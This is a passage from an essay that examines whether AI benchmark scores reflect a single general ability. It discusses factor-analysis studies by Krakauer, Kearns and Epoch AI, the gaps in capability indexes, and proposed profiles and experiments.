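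They then gave ten models three tests that psychologists use with people. The models' average on these tests correlated 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. But scores on one test, in which the model completes a pattern of pictures, correlated only 0.09 with the benchmark average. This could reflect a separate ability, but with so few models the true correlation could easily be 0.6.

The models also failed differently from people. In one task, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can't contain one. People found it hard to remember what they had already done. The models could see a complete record of their moves, yet several scored close to zero on the hardest picture version. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to struggle in the same conditions as people. A model and a person with the same total score may therefore have reached it in different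 ways, as may two people with the same g score.

### What rose and what fell

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports the strongest general factor of all, explaining 90 per cent of the variance. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but 58 per cent of the possible scores were missing. The factor comes from only five benchmarks and the 19 models that had scores on all five. These benchmarks test general knowledge, science, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and writing short programs.

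Krakauer uses "the fall of G" to mean that the general factor explained less of the variance in models' scores. Its share fell from 92 per cent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77 per cent among those released in the next six months. This doesn't mean that models became less capable, since their average score rose from 59 to 80 per cent. The later models differed from one another in more ways, so a model's score on one test was a poorer guide to its other scores. Krakauer attributes this to companies starting to specialise instead of all training larger networks on more data.

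The explanation is plausible, but each period contains only seven models. On a slightly smaller set of tests, the average correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.73. If the true correlation between two tests were still 0.90, a sample of seven models would show 0.73 or less roughly one time in ten. The periods also differ in length. Krakauer says models within a period span only a few months, but the first period lasted thirteen months, which left more time for general improvement to raise the correlations. Models also have less room to differ as scores approach 100 per cent, which can lower correlations.

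The last group, four models tested on four benchmarks, had a share of only 64 per cent. Krakauer treats this as a description until there is more data. Using his own statistical test, he found a general factor in every group large enough to analyse, and no second factor in any of them that was larger than chance could produce.

### A general factor without a general ability

Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. AI capability scores can also correlate because they share a common cause.

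Suppose every AI company has one team working on translating poetry and another on designing circuits, and neither team's work helps the other. Both skills improve at a similar pace. Across models released at different times, this shared trend gives the scores for each skill a standard deviation of 10 points. Each team's luck and choices add separate noise with a standard deviation of 5.

The variance of each score is 10² + 5² = 125, of which the shared trend contributes 100, so the correlation between scores is 100 ÷ 125 = 0.8. Among models released on the same date, the trend is the same for all of them, so the correlation is zero. A model in this group that is unusually good at poetry is no more likely than the others to be good at circuits.

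With five scores of this kind, the first principal component would explain 84 per cent of the variance, even though the skills have nothing in common except a shared trend over time. A result like Krakauer's 90 per cent could therefore arise largely without a general ability.

To check whether the benchmark scores were correlated only because they all rose over time, Krakauer estimated how much each score rose with release date and subtracted that trend. All the correlations remained positive, and the general factor still explained 77 per cent of the variance. With 19 models and five unrelated scores, that figure would rarely exceed 41 per cent, so release dates don't fully explain the correlations.

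But models released in the same week can still differ greatly in size and cost, because companies often release a large model together with a small, cheap one. The large one tends to be better at almost everything. We could replace "date" with "size" in the example about poetry and circuits without changing any of the numbers.

Kearns examined the effect of model size directly, using 4,395 models and 19 tasks, including counting objects, detecting sarcasm and tracking items that people swap. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after controlling for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, so size explains some of the correlation but leaves much of it unexplained. Some of the rest may come from the quality of the training data, which parameter counts don't measure.

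He also makes the stronger claim that the general factor in such studies is best explained as a stand-in for size. A standard factor model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the tasks shared. He then built a model in which size influences the abilities and scores follow an S-shaped curve, much like Epoch's, and found three main factors, which accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent.

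His own comparison undermines this claim. When he used the curve but left out size, he got nearly the same three factors, with 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The curve, not size, seems to have split the dominant factor. His factors could also correlate with one another, and correlated factors can have a general factor above them, as Thurstone's did. The sample is also less impressive than it looks, because the leaderboard he used covers only 64 distinct architectures.

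Selective release may strengthen the general factor further. A company that trained a model that was very good at programming but poor at everything else might never release it. Published scores would then include fewer uneven models than companies actually produce.

### Claudiness

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that could produce the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities that each take separate work, and developers improve them all because customers want them all.

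Epoch ran a principal component analysis on newer benchmarks to look for differences beyond general capability. The first component's weights were all positive, and it explained about half the variance. This is much less than Krakauer's 90 per cent, probably in part because Epoch's benchmarks were more varied.

The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were relatively good at office work in a simulated company, operating a desktop computer and building factories in the game Factorio. They scored low if they were relatively good at understanding videos, predicting the motion of objects in pictures and solving the hardest FrontierMath problems. The top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the bottom five were all from OpenAI, so Epoch called the component "Claudiness".

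Anthropic concentrated on models that write software and carry out long tasks, and these models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Epoch regards this as slight evidence for the contingent world.

The component also looks a little like the difference between building and problem-solving, with long tasks done by agents at one end and the hardest mathematics at the other. But vision is at the same end as mathematics, and the pattern may reflect two companies' priorities at one time. Epoch also estimated missing scores from similar models. The pattern would be more convincing if it appeared again among newer models from other companies.

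### What the indexes leave out

The ECI combined 41 benchmarks by June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch's analysis of Claudiness names 18 of them, and *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* adds four older ones. ARC-AGI brings the total to 23. The works that Haznitrama and colleagues cite also identify nine of the ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis.

The table below groups these benchmarks by the main ability they test. A benchmark counts as building if the model has to produce a working program or design, operate software or fix a fault, even if someone else has specified the task exactly.

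| Kind | Epoch's index (23 of 41) | Artificial Analysis set (9 of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem-solving | 14 | 5 |
| Building | 9 | 4 |
| Winning | 0 | 0 |
| Peace-making | 0 | 0 |
| Living well | 0 | 0 |

Some of these choices are debatable. Balrog, a collection of computer games, counts as problem-solving because the player faces fixed rules and no rival with its own aims. Two coding tests, Aider polyglot and LiveCodeBench, count as building but could count as problem-solving because they consist of short exercises. τ²-bench, in which the model helps a simulated customer fix a problem, comes closest to testing how a model deals with other people. It counts as building because the customer and the model usually have the same goal.

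The 18 missing components of Epoch's index might include one or two exceptions, and Artificial Analysis has since revised its own index. Still, filling the last three rows would take a very different set of tests. Even the building row overstates how much these benchmarks cover, since hardly any of them require a model to decide what is worth making.

Epoch looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. Its formula needs scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out benchmarks with Elo ratings, which rise and fall as competitors beat one another. As a result, the index can't easily include contests between models or simulated businesses scored by their bank balance, although Epoch didn't set out to exclude winning. Agreements that have to last ten years are even harder to include.

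As with IQ tests, a factor is no guide to abilities the tests didn't measure. If ten benchmarks all correlate 0.75 with one another, a single factor explains 75 per cent of their variance. That figure is the same whether skill at mediation correlates 0.9 with those benchmarks or not at all, because the calculation doesn't include mediation. Haznitrama and colleagues' general factor is good evidence that answering hard science questions goes with writing working programs, but it provides no evidence about whether either goes with settling a quarrel.

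Factor analysis can also miss abilities that the tests do include. If every model scores zero on a benchmark, the scores have no variance and can't correlate with anything. The models could then show a strong general factor even though none of them can do what that benchmark tests.

### Profiles instead of totals

A profile avoids that problem by reporting each ability separately. In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They based their ten areas of ability, including mathematics, reasoning and long-term memory, on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence and weighted them equally. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories, a gap that a factor analysis of ordinary benchmarks would not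 reveal.

Hendrycks and colleagues also added the ten results into a total, which again raises the problem of how to weight them. A model that gained ten points in mathematics and lost ten in memory would have the same total, though it would be much less useful as an assistant that has to remember last week's meeting. They weighted the results equally, and readers can at least see and change those weights easily.

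Their ten areas come from a tradition of testing individuals on set problems, so the profile has much the same gaps as the indexes. Google DeepMind's cognitive taxonomy is broader because it includes social cognition (understanding other people) and metacognition, which is part of wisdom. But a swindler may have plenty of both, so having them is not the same as making peace or living well.

Another proposal, made by José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues in 2021, is to measure how general a system is separately from how capable it is. Suppose a test has five easy and five hard tasks in mathematics, and the same in languages. One system solves all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones, while another solves all the mathematics tasks and none of the language tasks. Both score 50 per cent, but the first is more general because its successes depend only on how hard the task is.

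This measure describes a single system, whereas a general factor describes the differences between many systems. It therefore doesn't need a large sample of models, but it does need a standard of difficulty, and different things are difficult for people and for machines. It also depends on which subjects are in the test, so adding ten tasks on making peace could make a system that had looked general look specialized.

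Krakauer prefers to count the dimensions along which models differ. He uses a formula that gives 1 if scores on all the tests rise and fall together and 5 if five tests are completely unrelated. For his 19 models, it gives about 1.2, or 1.6 after he removes the trend over time. The number is a useful summary of how varied the models are, but it cannot exceed the number of tests, and it misses the same things a factor does.

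Profiles seem to deserve more attention than any single total when the question is whether intelligence is one property or several. They keep disagreements about how to weight the abilities visible. Choosing which abilities to list still takes judgement, and nobody has yet published a profile with good measures of all five kinds.

### The data that would settle it

The most useful data set would contain many models that are alike in date, size and training budget, each with several scores for every kind of ability. Researchers could test winning by having the models compete repeatedly against the same opponents from equal positions. They could test peace-making by having the models mediate between people who have something to lose, and later checking whether the agreements held. They could test building by letting the models choose their own projects and asking the people who used the results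 to judge them. Living well is harder to measure, because researchers would first have to define good advice, then follow the people who took it.

Each ability needs at least two tests, which should use different formats. If two mediation tests correlate 0.7 with each other and 0.2 with mathematics, mediation passes both checks for construct validity. If they also correlate 0.7 with mathematics, the case for a separate ability is weak. With only one mediation test, a low correlation with mathematics might only mean that the test was unreliable.

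The sample also has to be large enough. If two abilities correlate 0.5 among ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9. With 50 models, the range narrows to about 0.3 to 0.7.

Nobody has 50 leading models of the same date and size, because only a few companies can afford to train one. Researchers could instead train many small models and vary what each one learns. They could also run experiments, which are better evidence than correlations. For example, they could give randomly chosen copies of one model extra training in negotiation, train the others for just as long in mathematics, and test both groups on every ability.

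In Epoch's deep world, training in either mathematics or negotiation would improve both abilities. In the contingent world, each group would improve mainly at what it had practised. Training in mathematics could also help negotiation but not the reverse, which would suggest that negotiating involves some ordinary problem-solving and something else.

Epoch suggests an easier test, which is to find a benchmark that measures something unusual and see whether scores on it correlate with general capability. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for those models. Companies could help by disclosing the kinds of tasks they used in training, even if they kept the tasks themselves secret.
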